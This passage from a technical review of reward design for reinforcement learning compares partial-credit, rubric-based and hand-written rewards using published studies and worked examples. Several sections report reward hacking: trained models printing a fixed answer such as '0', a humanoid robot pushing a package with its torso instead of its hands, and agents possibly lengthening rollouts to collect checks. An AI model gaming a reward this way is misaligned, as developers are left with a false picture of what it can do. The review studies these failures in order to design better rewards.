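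Partial credit is mainly meant to rank failures, which even a careful comparison of successes with failures would not test. A failed run that passes 30 checks should be closer to success than one that passes 10, but both have the same success label. The designer needs another outcome to test the ranking. For example, the agent could continue from where each failed run stopped, to see whether runs that had passed more checks succeed more often.

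Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, ran a related test on 392 programming problems that a model had failed in all 16 attempts. Another model compared each attempt with a correct program and judged whether the attempt needed only small fixes or had a more basic fault, such as the wrong algorithm. Both kinds of failure occurred on 318 problems. On 116 of these (36%), the best-scoring attempt with a basic fault passed more tests than the best-scoring attempt that needed only small fixes. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and outscored a program with a better method and a small bug.

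This helps explain why partial credit did not improve their final results. They compared a reward for the share of tests passed with a reward for success alone on three models, and repeated the comparison on one of them with a second training algorithm. The average success rates differed by 0.3 points or less in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, partial credit was 2.2 points worse. Their algorithms had no critic, so the results might not carry over to Terminal-RSI.

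Combining partial credit with a success term seems to work better than partial credit alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with several rewards and tested it on two sets of programming problems:

| Reward | Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% | 29.6% |
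| Success plus share of tests passed | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| Success plus reweighted tests | 40.4% | 33.1% |

Adding the unweighted share of tests passed to the success reward gained only about one point. Reweighting the tests made a larger difference on the Codeforces problems. It gives more credit for tests the model rarely passes and less for tests that resemble many others in difficulty. Without reweighting, a large number of easy tests can dominate the reward. Terminal-RSI counts every check equally within a task, so it could have the same problem.

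Ranking every success above every failure does not prevent reward hacking either. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program received a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0.2 for running without an error but giving a wrong answer. The trained models solved fewer problems than the comparison model. They often wrote programs that printed a fixed answer, such as "0", whatever the question.

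### The training results

Rescoring old rollouts shows how the new formula would have distributed reward, but the agent might behave differently once it trains on that formula. The training results cover five stages, starting from the model Qwen3.8-27B. In the two rewriting stages, the agent turns successful rollouts into written plans, carries out those plans in new rollouts, and learns to imitate the new rollouts that pass the verifier.

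| Stage | Reward | Average success on four test suites |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 20.7% |
| First rewriting | None | 34.3% |
| First reinforcement learning phase | Old | 44.5% |
| Second rewriting | None | 48.8% |
| Second reinforcement learning phase | New | 50.6% |

The agent improved by 30 points overall. The first phase, with the old reward, added 10.3 points, and the second, with the new reward, added only 1.8. This doesn't show that the old reward was better, because the second phase started from a stronger agent, used one-fifth the learning rate, and kept the critic from the first phase.

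The 1.8-point gain is also fragile. It comes from a version of the agent saved after 18 steps. Two steps later, scores on all four suites were no higher than at the start of the phase. Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 were the hardest suites for the starting model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gain was 2.4 points, or about one and a half tasks out of 63.

Yang and colleagues also ran the second phase with the old reward, from the same starting agent. At step 18, the agent trained with the new reward scored higher on three suites and 0.19 points lower on the fourth. This is the most direct comparison available, and it slightly favours the new reward. But each reward appears to have been tested in only one run, and random variation between runs could easily explain differences this small.

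The two rewards may also have led to different behaviour. Rollouts grew from about 84 to 117 turns with the new reward and shrank from about 76 to 61 with the old one. Longer rollouts could mean that the agent was more persistent or was repeating work to collect more checks, and according to the paper, length alone doesn't show which.

The paper acknowledges that learning rates, rewards and starting models changed together, and says a matched comparison of the rewards during training is still needed. The proposed comparison includes the old reward, a version that only limits the partial credit, a version that only adds the success term, and the full new reward, with the divisors varied separately. The paper also calls for repeated training runs and separate tests of the inherited critic, the method of assigning credit to turns, and the alternation between rewriting and reinforcement learning.

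## Rubric criteria and other rewards with no independent success label

A program decided whether the terminal agent had succeeded, but no program can decide whether an answer to a medical question is good. Designers therefore often have a second language model, the judge, mark each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that question. Each criterion is a reward component.

Without a success label, the designer can't calculate a criterion's discriminative power, but can still measure how much its scores vary between answers, how consistently the judge scores the same answer, and how well the criterion agrees with the rest of the rubric. A criterion can do well on all three measures and still be unrelated to whether the answer is good.

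### Estimating quality from a pattern of verdicts

Exam designers use item response theory to estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply the same idea to rubrics and call their method Rubric Response Theory. Each answer has a hidden quality $z$, and its chance of satisfying criterion $j$ is

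$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The *difficulty* $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of satisfying the criterion. The *discrimination* $a_j$, which must be positive, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point.

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The rubric has two criteria worth one point each, both with a discrimination of 1. Warning about bleeding has a difficulty of 0, so half of the answers of average quality ($z$ = 0) include this warning. Asking about kidney problems has a difficulty of 2, so only 2% of average answers include this question.

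| | Warns about bleeding | Asks about kidneys | Points | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Yes | No | 1 of 2 | 0.43 |
| Answer B | No | Yes | 1 of 2 | 0.62 |

The estimate is the most probable quality given the verdicts, starting from the assumption that quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For answer A, it is the $z$ that maximises

$$\log \Phi(z) + \log\big(1 - \Phi(z-2)\big) - \frac{z^2}{2}$$

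For answer B, the verdicts are reversed, so the first two terms become $\log(1 - \Phi(z)) + \log \Phi(z-2)$. B gets the higher estimate because weak answers rarely ask about kidneys. With a logistic curve, a common alternative, A and B would instead tie, because difficulty would not affect the ranking.

If these were the only two answers in the group, the points would give both an advantage of 0, while the quality estimates would give −0.71 and +0.71. Training on the estimates would therefore reinforce the answer that left out the bleeding risk, even though that risk is probably the more important point. The estimate depends on what each verdict indicates about overall quality, not on how much the criterion matters or how many points the rubric's author assigned to it. Satisfying an additional criterion always raises the estimate if the other verdicts stay the same, so the method can reorder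 two answers only if each satisfies a criterion that the other misses.

### Updating the parameters during training

A new question has no past answers from which to estimate difficulty and discrimination, so a small network predicts both from the text of the question and the criterion. Yazdani and colleagues keep adjusting this network as the policy changes. One training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each of 32 questions, and the judge, GPT-5.5, gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion.
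2. Holding the difficulties and discriminations fixed, the training code finds each answer's most probable quality and uses it as the reward in GRPO.
3. Holding the qualities fixed, it makes one small update to the network so that the predicted chances fit the verdicts better.

If the policy learns to warn about bleeding, more answers pass and the network lowers that criterion's difficulty. Because the method assumes an average quality of 0 throughout training, improvement appears mainly as lower difficulties. A quality estimate of 0.5 therefore represents a higher standard late in training than at the start. This does no harm in GRPO, which only compares answers from the same step.

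The method also handles mastered steps differently from the airline procedure, which would have cut the reward for a correct cancellation once 97% of rollouts contained one. In an item response model, passing a criterion with a 97% chance of success raises the estimate only slightly, but failing it has about 32 times as much effect (0.97 / 0.03). The penalty for failing a mastered step therefore grows as the policy improves.

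### Results of Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of questions covering medicine, science and more general requests. They compared their method with standard GRPO, which used the rubric points, and with POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria where the current answers differ.

| Training reward | Criteria satisfied, average of four datasets |
|---|---|
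| None (before training) | 71.0% |
| Rubric points (standard GRPO) | 73.4% |
| POW3R | 74.3% |
| Rubric Response Theory, network fixed | 74.6% |
| Rubric Response Theory, network updated | 75.1% |

The full method beat standard GRPO by 1.7 points, but each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be luck. The gain didn't carry over to two other models, where the difference was −0.2 points on Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trained models' typical answers were shorter than those from standard GRPO on every dataset, so they didn't satisfy more criteria simply by writing more.

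A separate test gives some idea of which parts of the method matter. The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the answer's other verdicts. Over all criteria together, the AUC was 79.5%. Fixing every discrimination at 1 lowered it only to 79.4%, while averaging the other verdicts, with no item response model, gave 69.3%.

Most of that 10-point improvement comes from knowing which criteria are hard. This knowledge doesn't help to predict which of several answers to the same question will satisfy a particular criterion, because the criterion is equally hard for all of them. On that narrower test, all three methods scored 65.8%. GRPO also compares answers to the same question, so the narrower result is probably the more relevant one. (Discrimination did help in another test, where it made the ranking of answers more stable after the researchers deliberately corrupted some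 verdicts.)

The savings in judging may be more useful than the gain in scores. The expected information from judging a criterion is

$$I_j(z) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{P_j(1-P_j)}, \qquad u = a_j(z-b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. With a discrimination of 1, this is 0.64 for a criterion with a 50% chance of success and 0.16 for one with a 97% chance. The researchers judged the most informative criteria first and updated the quality estimates after each one. By judging only half of the criteria, they kept the average score within 0.1 points of standard GRPO with full judging, and cut the time per training step by 24 to 29% on the two datasets they timed.

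### Weighting by variation or by reliability

POW3R and another method, DIVA, keep the weighted sum but change its weights. According to Yazdani and colleagues, POW3R adjusts human-set weights based on how much the verdicts differ between the current answers, while DIVA weights each criterion by the variance of its scores. This directs training towards criteria that can affect a group-normalised reward. But a yes-or-no criterion has its maximum variance whenever half of the answers satisfy it, whatever its subject. A criterion about bullet points, or one on which the judge guesses at random, could reach that maximum.

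Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, deal with the second problem by having the judge mark each answer several times. If $q$ is the chance that the judge passes a given answer, the variance of a single verdict splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{verdict}) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(q)}_{\text{between answers}} + \underbrace{E[q(1-q)]}_{\text{judge's inconsistency}}$$

If half of the answers always pass a criterion and the other half always fail it, the verdicts have a variance of 0.25 when each answer is judged once. The variance is the same if the judge decides each verdict by coin toss. It comes entirely from differences between answers in the first case, and entirely from the judge's inconsistency in the second. Judging each answer several times distinguishes the two cases.

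If $c$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, the reliability of the average of $K$ verdicts is

$$\rho_K = \frac{Kc}{1 + (K-1)c}$$

Yin and colleagues use five verdicts and keep a criterion if there is at least a 55% probability that its reliability is 0.5 or more. This only requires $c$ to be at least 1/6. They also keep criteria with large weights regardless of the result, and any criterion with insufficient evidence.

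Filtering the rubric raised the average score across five test sets from 30.6% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs. Both models also beat POW3R. Removing the same share of criteria at random made the smaller model worse, so it mattered which criteria were removed. The method is sensitive to its threshold. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the smaller model gained 3.5 points with a threshold of 55%, gained 0.5 with 40%, and lost 1.6 with 70%.

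A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always choose its most likely next word, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it used a lot of reasoning. They note that their formula measures reproducibility, not correctness.

### How a rubric can agree with itself and miss the goal

Agreement between criteria can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a medical question, and a judge that favors long answers scores them on thoroughness, clear structure and use of evidence. The three scores may agree only because they all reflect length.

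| | 50 long answers | 50 short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that satisfies each criterion | 80% | 20% |
| Share that gives correct advice | 40% | 60% |

If the verdicts are otherwise independent, each pair of criteria has a phi of 0.36. The number of other criteria an answer satisfies predicts the remaining verdict with an AUC of 0.74, better than the 65.8% on real rubrics. Yet each criterion has a phi of −0.12 with correct advice, and about 40% of the answers that satisfy all three criteria are correct, compared with 60% of those that satisfy none.

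An item response model would fit these verdicts well and give each criterion high discrimination, but the hidden quality it measured would be length. Predicting each verdict only from the others, as Yazdani and colleagues do, stops a criterion from correlating with itself, but it can't remove an error that all the criteria share. Updating the parameters during training wouldn't help either, because the new verdicts would come from the same judge. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) warn that updating the criteria along with the policy can create feedback loops and dependence on the evaluator.

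The model also can't show that a criterion is harmful, because it requires every discrimination to be positive. An audit with success labels would give such a criterion a negative correlation, but the closest this model can give to a warning is a discrimination near zero. The requirement also causes problems when criteria conflict, such as when one rewards completeness and another brevity, because no single quality can raise the chance of satisfying both.

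Near-duplicate criteria are another problem because the model counts them as separate evidence. Yazdani and colleagues found that the estimated quality accounted for 73 to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Much of the rest was between criteria with similar wording.

### A robot whose reward and success label came from one model

In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to close a laptop, put a toy duck in a basket, push a T-shaped block into place and stack cups. The policy produces a series of actions and a video of the expected result. A second network, the world model, predicts a video of what those actions would lead to. The reward is higher when the two videos match and when the last predicted frame looks like a picture of the finished task.

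The researchers then checked whether this reward separated successes from failures. A classifier labeled each rollout as a success or failure based on the last frame predicted by the same world model. Successful rollouts had clearly higher rewards on the laptop and cup tasks, but the rewards overlapped heavily on the other two tasks. If the world model wrongly predicts that the gripper has caught a cup, the reward can be too high and the rollout can be wrongly labeled a success. Qiao and colleagues therefore say that the correlation holds only "within the model space".

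They also tested the policy on a real robot, where average success rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. This is much better evidence that the reward was useful. The laptop and cup tasks, where the reward had separated predicted successes most clearly, improved by 46 and 50 points. The block task improved by 26 points and the duck task by 5, although the duck task started at 95% and had little room to improve. The circular test may therefore have contained some real information, but nobody could have known how much without the robot trials.

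### Emotional videos and a shared evaluator

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EmoReward*, use correlations to set reward weights, much as the airline procedure does. They train a model to generate videos that convey a particular emotion. Seven reward sources score features such as facial expression, body language and natural motion. After one training run, the researchers correlate each source's scores with those of VideoAlign, an existing model that rates general video quality, and use the correlations to set the weights for the next run. Source $k$, with correlation $\rho_k$, has its weight multiplied by

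$$m_k = \exp\left(\frac{\rho_k - \bar\rho}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation and the exponent can't go beyond ±1. The average was 0.126. The highest correlation was 0.429, which gives a multiplier of exp(0.606), or 1.83. The source that earned it takes 60% of its own score from VideoAlign, so it was partly correlating with itself. VideoAlign also supplies half of the total training reward, which means that its errors can affect the reward in three ways.

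Three other sources gave the same score to every video. The method recorded their undefined correlations as zero and gave them a multiplier of 0.78. (Separate checks on whether a source has usable evidence can exclude it altogether.)

Zheng and colleagues say that a source's correlation measures agreement with VideoAlign, not emotional fidelity, and that the top source's correlation can't serve as independent validation. They tested only one transition from a first run to a recalibrated one, and they warn that repeating the process could reinforce errors in the reference score. They also replayed the recorded scores with 27 combinations of settings. The new weights did better than fixed ones on the last part of the data in 23 combinations, but never did better on average over the whole record.

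Some evidence suggests that VideoAlign is a poor measure of emotion. With two of three training algorithms, training on the VideoAlign score alone raised that score but lowered emotion accuracy, as measured by an image model not used in training. With one of those two, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.7%, though each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The full EmoReward system raised accuracy to 67.4%.

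Eighteen people also rated videos for 30 prompts. For emotional fidelity, 60.0% of the ratings of EmoReward's videos were "good" and 15.4% were "bad". Training on VideoAlign alone gave 53.0% good and 31.5% bad, and the untrained model got 43.3% good and 21.9% bad. EmoReward as a whole did best, but this doesn't show whether the correlation-based weights helped, because the system also adds the new reward sources and adjusts their weights for each video.

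### What an independent sample would add

A modest number of independent labels can show that a reward is circular. In the example with long and short answers, suppose medical experts check whether each of the 100 answers gives correct advice. The correlation of −0.12 would have a standard error of about 0.1 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.08. That interval would rule out a correlation as high as the 0.36 that the criteria have with each other, though it wouldn't prove that the criteria are harmful.

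The experts should judge each answer as a whole, without seeing the rubric or the judge's verdicts. If they only check whether the judge applied each criterion correctly, they can find marking errors but not important omissions from the rubric. They should also rate several answers to each question, so the designer can calculate correlations within questions, as in an ordinary audit. The experts may share some of the judge's biases, including a preference for long answers, so real outcomes are better where they exist, as in the robot trials.

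Yin and colleagues' study includes both kinds of expert check. In one, experts marked individual criteria, and their agreement with the same judge's reward signal rose from 72% with the unfiltered rubric to 96% with the filtered one. This increase is hard to interpret because disagreements over pass or fail fell from 28% of the items to 2%, but the filter removed only 15% of the items, so filtering alone can't explain the fall. The rules for the experts also differed, since they could mark a criterion as irrelevant only when assessing the filtered version.

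In the other check, which was simpler and more convincing, experts compared answers from the two trained models without knowing which was which. They preferred the model trained with the filter on 72 of 100 health questions and the other model on 9, with 19 ties. On finance and law questions, they preferred the filtered model 79 to 18, with 3 ties. This is good evidence for the filter as a whole, but it doesn't show which criteria's weights are justified. To test that, the designer could correlate scores on each criterion with the experts' overall ratings, and repeat this with new answers after further training.

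## Hand-written rewards compared with human rankings of behaviour

A designer can also check a hand-written reward against human judgement before training anything. A person watches pairs of recorded rollouts and picks the better one in each pair. The designer then adds up the reward for each rollout and counts how often the person's choice has the higher total. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) calls this measure of agreement the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (a trajectory is another name for a rollout). It helped designers choose better rewards in two small studies. But in the second study, one reward trained policies that always succeeded, while another with a similar coefficient trained policies that never did.

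### Five landings ranked by hand

The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, introduced earlier. It is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, minus the number that have opposite orders, all divided by √(number of pairs not tied in the person's ranking × number of pairs not tied under the reward).

Suppose a designer wants a spacecraft to land on a pad. The reward is 100 for a safe landing, −100 for a crash, and −1 for each second of engine use. An expert ranks five recorded attempts from best to worst:

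| Attempt | What happened | Engine use | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Landed on the pad | 20 s | 80 |
| B | Hovered, then landed on the pad | 40 s | 60 |
| C | Landed safely beside the pad | 20 s | 80 |
| D | Crashed quickly | 5 s | −105 |
| E | Hovered, then crashed | 40 s | −140 |

The reward ranks eight of the ten pairs in the same order as the expert. It ties A with C, and it ranks C above B although the expert preferred B. The coefficient is therefore (8 − 1) / √(10 × 9) = 0.74. Both problem pairs involve C, because the reward is as high for landing beside the pad as for landing on it. The designer can find this fault only by looking at the pairs.

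Suppose the designer has only success labels, with A and B as the successes. Of the six pairs of a success and a failure, the reward gets four right, gets one wrong and ties one. The other four pairs tie in the labels, so the coefficient falls to (4 − 1) / √(6 × 9) = 0.41. Even a reward with no ties that ranked both successes at the top would score only 0.77. Leaving out the pairs that tie in the labels raises the original reward's coefficient to 0.55. For a reward without ties, this version of the coefficient equals 2 × AUC − 1, so it doesn't depend on the success rate.

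Success labels also omit the expert's preference for the quick crash over the slow one. A human ranking includes that preference, so researchers could use the ranking to test whether partial credit like the terminal agent's ranks failures correctly.

The ranking can include gambles as well as single rollouts. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a driving reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips averages 4 per trip, so it scores higher than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 for staying parked to score higher.

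The rollouts in a pair should start from the same state so that potential-based shaping doesn't change their order. Designers often use this shaping to speed up learning. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any score for states. Over an endless rollout these terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state, so the returns of two rollouts with the same start shift by the same amount. Two rewards can therefore have the same coefficient even if a policy learns much faster from one of them.

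(A known reward can replace the person. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) both score learned rewards in this way.)

### How experts' rewards go wrong

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for a small grid game called Hungry-Thirsty. Food and water are in different corners. The agent's goal is to be free of hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents.

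Of the final rewards, 53% were wrong for at least one placement of the food and water, meaning that the policy that earned the most reward was not the one that ate the most. One participant gave the agent 0.5 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. With food and water in opposite corners, the agent earned the most under this reward by staying hungry beside the water. An agent nine steps from the food has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty, while waiting by the water reliably earns reward.

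Most participants (83%) set their reward values by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The coefficient could help reveal this kind of mistake because it uses the total reward of a whole rollout. An agent that waits by the water for 200 steps would collect about 100 points, and the designer could compare this with the totals for agents that eat.

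### Did the coefficient help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners with the same game. Participants saw a ranking of 12 rollouts, then repeatedly chose between two rewards:

| Information about the two rewards | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward values only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Values and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Values, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

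To decide which reward was better, the researchers trained agents with three algorithms and 18 combinations of settings, ten times each, which makes it unlikely that the better reward merely suited one algorithm. However, they generated the ranking from the number of steps without hunger instead of asking a person, and they judged the trained agents by the same measure. The coefficient therefore showed participants how well their reward agreed with the measure used to judge the agents. A real expert's ranking could be less helpful.

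The sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulator in which a vehicle has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better clip in 148 pairs of videos. All participants could see the total reward for each clip they reviewed, but only six could also see the coefficient.

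Policies trained with those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the 20% comes entirely from one participant, whose reward led to 99% success. Average workload was 2.8 with the coefficient and 4.1 without it.

Across all 11 final rewards, the correlation between the coefficient and landing success is about 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.9. The three rewards with coefficients below 0.5 never produced a landing on the pad. Among the eight above 0.6, success ranged from 0 to 100%. A low coefficient therefore seems to be a good reason to reject a reward, but a fairly high one is not enough to accept it. Two of the rewards show how little can separate success from failure:

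| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance to the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Change in speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Change in leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Each step of engine use (per engine) | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **Coefficient** | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| **Landings on the pad** | 0% | 100% |

The engine penalty may be the reason, because firing one engine for 100 steps cancels the entire landing bonus. The penalty barely affected how the reward ranked the recorded clips, but it could have led a policy in training to use its engines too little to learn to land.

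The number of ranked pairs matters too. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used the coefficient to filter rewards that a language model wrote for a racing game. The model wrote ten rewards per round, and the system trained agents only with the five that best matched preferences from earlier rounds. In a later check of how well the coefficient predicted which trained agents would be preferred, it did comfortably better than chance only with about 100 preferences. Each run had collected at most 40, so the filter probably did little.

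### Learning the weights from rankings

Tuning by hand remained slow in the Lunar Lander study. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise the coefficient directly. A small change in a weight usually leaves the order of every pair unchanged, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, so they used a smooth version:

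$$\tilde\sigma = \text{mean of } y \tanh\big(\alpha(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two rollouts, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. As $\alpha$ grows, each pair contributes either +1 or −1, as in the original coefficient without ties.

The usual alternative, cross-entropy loss, has a much steeper slope for pairs that the model gets badly wrong. With $\alpha$ = 1 and a gap of 3 points in the wrong direction, its slope is 0.95, compared with 0.01 for the smooth coefficient. The smooth coefficient's small slope limits the effect of mislabelled pairs, but also slows learning from correct labels that contradict the model.

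In the racing game, the researchers used 1,429 pairs labelled by lap time to learn a single weight, for progress along the track. Learning with the smooth coefficient gave a weight of 7.0, and cross-entropy gave 0.5. Agents trained with these weights averaged laps of 270.7 and 277.7 seconds respectively, compared with 276.0 seconds for the default weight of 1.0. In Lunar Lander, success was 70% with the smooth coefficient and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference well within the noise. Success was 100% with the simulator's own hand-written reward.

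Raising a component's weight did not always produce more of the behaviour it rewarded. For an aggressive driving style, the method raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.7 and almost removed the collision penalty. The cars left the track more often than with the default reward, but they did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish significantly higher.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

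Even a reward that describes the task correctly may work only with the algorithm and settings its designer used. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of Hungry-Thirsty rewards by how well agents trained with them performed, then changed one part of the training and ranked them again:

| Training methods compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau-b between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
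| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |

A2C and DDQN are two other learning algorithms. Each score averages only ten runs, so the scores are noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero. But some large differences persisted in 1,000 new runs. With one reward, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

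The experts' rewards had the same weakness. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had also tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031. This test is rather strict, since a final reward counts as overfit even if it is the best choice for the other two algorithms.

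The alignment coefficient can't reveal this problem, and neither can an audit before training. But a designer who relies on the coefficient can't overfit the reward to a training algorithm.

### Recalibrating on the same rollouts

A designer can overfit a reward to a set of rollouts as well as to an algorithm. Each time the designer resets the weights using the same log, part of the apparent improvement comes from chance patterns in that log. Suppose a designer has 15 ranked pairs and tries 50 rewards that are unrelated to the ranking. Each reward's coefficient has a standard error of about 0.26, so the highest of the 50 would be nearly 0.6 on average. Fifty small adjustments to one reward would still inflate the result, but by less, because the versions resemble each other. Recalibrating a reward from success labels carries the same risk.

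As in a single audit, held-out tasks are the main safeguard, but repeated adjustment requires three groups of tasks: one to set the weights, a second to compare versions, and a third to test the final version once. A narrow set of tasks can hide flaws in a reward. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, 83% of the experts' rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners. Each recalibration should also use new rollouts, so that chance patterns in the old ones don't influence the weights again.

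Retraining with new random seeds helps show whether a reward scored well by luck. Booth and colleagues chose one reward for closer study because its results differed widely between algorithms. Over ten runs, it averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but the first estimate of it was nearly twice the second, as often happens when researchers select an extreme result. A designer who keeps the best of several recalibrated rewards should therefore retrain with new seeds before trusting its score, and ideally with another learning rate or algorithm too.

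### Automated reward writers

Language models can now write and revise rewards with little human help. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reads a simulator's code and writes 16 candidate rewards, each with separately recorded components. The system trains a policy with every working candidate, selects the reward whose policy gets the best task score, and prompts GPT-4 to improve it, continuing for five rounds.

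GPT-4 also receives the value of each component at several points during training, because the task score alone doesn't show which component to change. A component that stays flat, for example, may be too hard to earn or have too little weight. These records are weaker evidence than an audit because they don't compare successful and failed rollouts, and a component can rise simply because training rewards it.

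Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The researchers trained policies on each final reward five times, which guards against a lucky run. But they used the same algorithm and settings as in the search, so the rewards might not work as well with other algorithms or settings.

Machine-written rewards seem particularly prone to poor weights. In the racing study, Ma and colleagues compared the language model's rewards with the best one it had produced. After they retuned only the weights, the average correlation with the best reward was close to 1, so the rewards had much the same components but different weights.

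Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks and write a reward component for each. After training, it examines images from three rollouts per policy alongside the component values at each step. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, describes what went wrong, and uses the average subtask score to choose which reward to revise.

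In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package with both hands. Under an early policy, the robot delivered the package by leaning on it with its torso, so the problem did not show in the success rate. The agent detected the posture in the images and the low values for hand contact. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the hands scored 0.8 and 0.1, the robot would get a tenth of that reward.

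Lee and colleagues compared their agent with Eureka, using GPT-5 for both. GPT-4.1 watched videos of the trained policies and rated how well they followed the instructions, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Success, new agent | Success, Eureka | Instruction rating, new agent | Instruction rating, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks (average) | 90% | 87% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
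| Humanoid: push an object | 67% | 80% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Humanoid: deliver a package | 100% | 95% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Humanoid: go through a door | 0% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Humanoid: basketball | 0% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The closer inspection did not clearly raise success rates. On the tabletop tasks, the new agent was the only method to solve a charger-plugging task (67% against 0%), but it did worse than Eureka at stacking cubes and inserting a peg. On the humanoid tasks, it averaged 42% success against 52%.

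The evidence for better behaviour is stronger, particularly on the package task. Lee and colleagues also added the agent's features to Eureka one at a time on the charger and package tasks. Analysing the rollouts raised the average instruction rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%. Dividing the instruction into subtasks then appeared to raise success to 100%, but the full system's results on the individual tasks average 83%, so this gain is doubtful.

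GPT-4.1 gave full marks to basketball policies that never scored, and this task accounts for more than half of the new agent's lead in the humanoid ratings. In the racing study, its judgements matched those of human experts on only 63% of pairs when it had video alone, and on 74% when it also had numerical data. The experts agreed with each other on 79%. Human rankings of the robot videos would be a better test of whether the new agent's policies follow instructions more closely.

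## Steps that success requires but that do not predict it

If the airline agent looks up the booking in every rollout, the lookup never varies and its correlation with success is undefined. The lookup is still necessary, because the agent can't cancel a reservation without knowing its number. An audit that compares successes with failures can't detect that the lookup is necessary, and such an audit led Modecrua and colleagues to set their reward for lookups to zero. A zero reward is usually harmless as long as the lookup still receives credit for the outcome. It becomes risky when the training method credits only steps that show measurable progress.

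### When a zero reward is harmless

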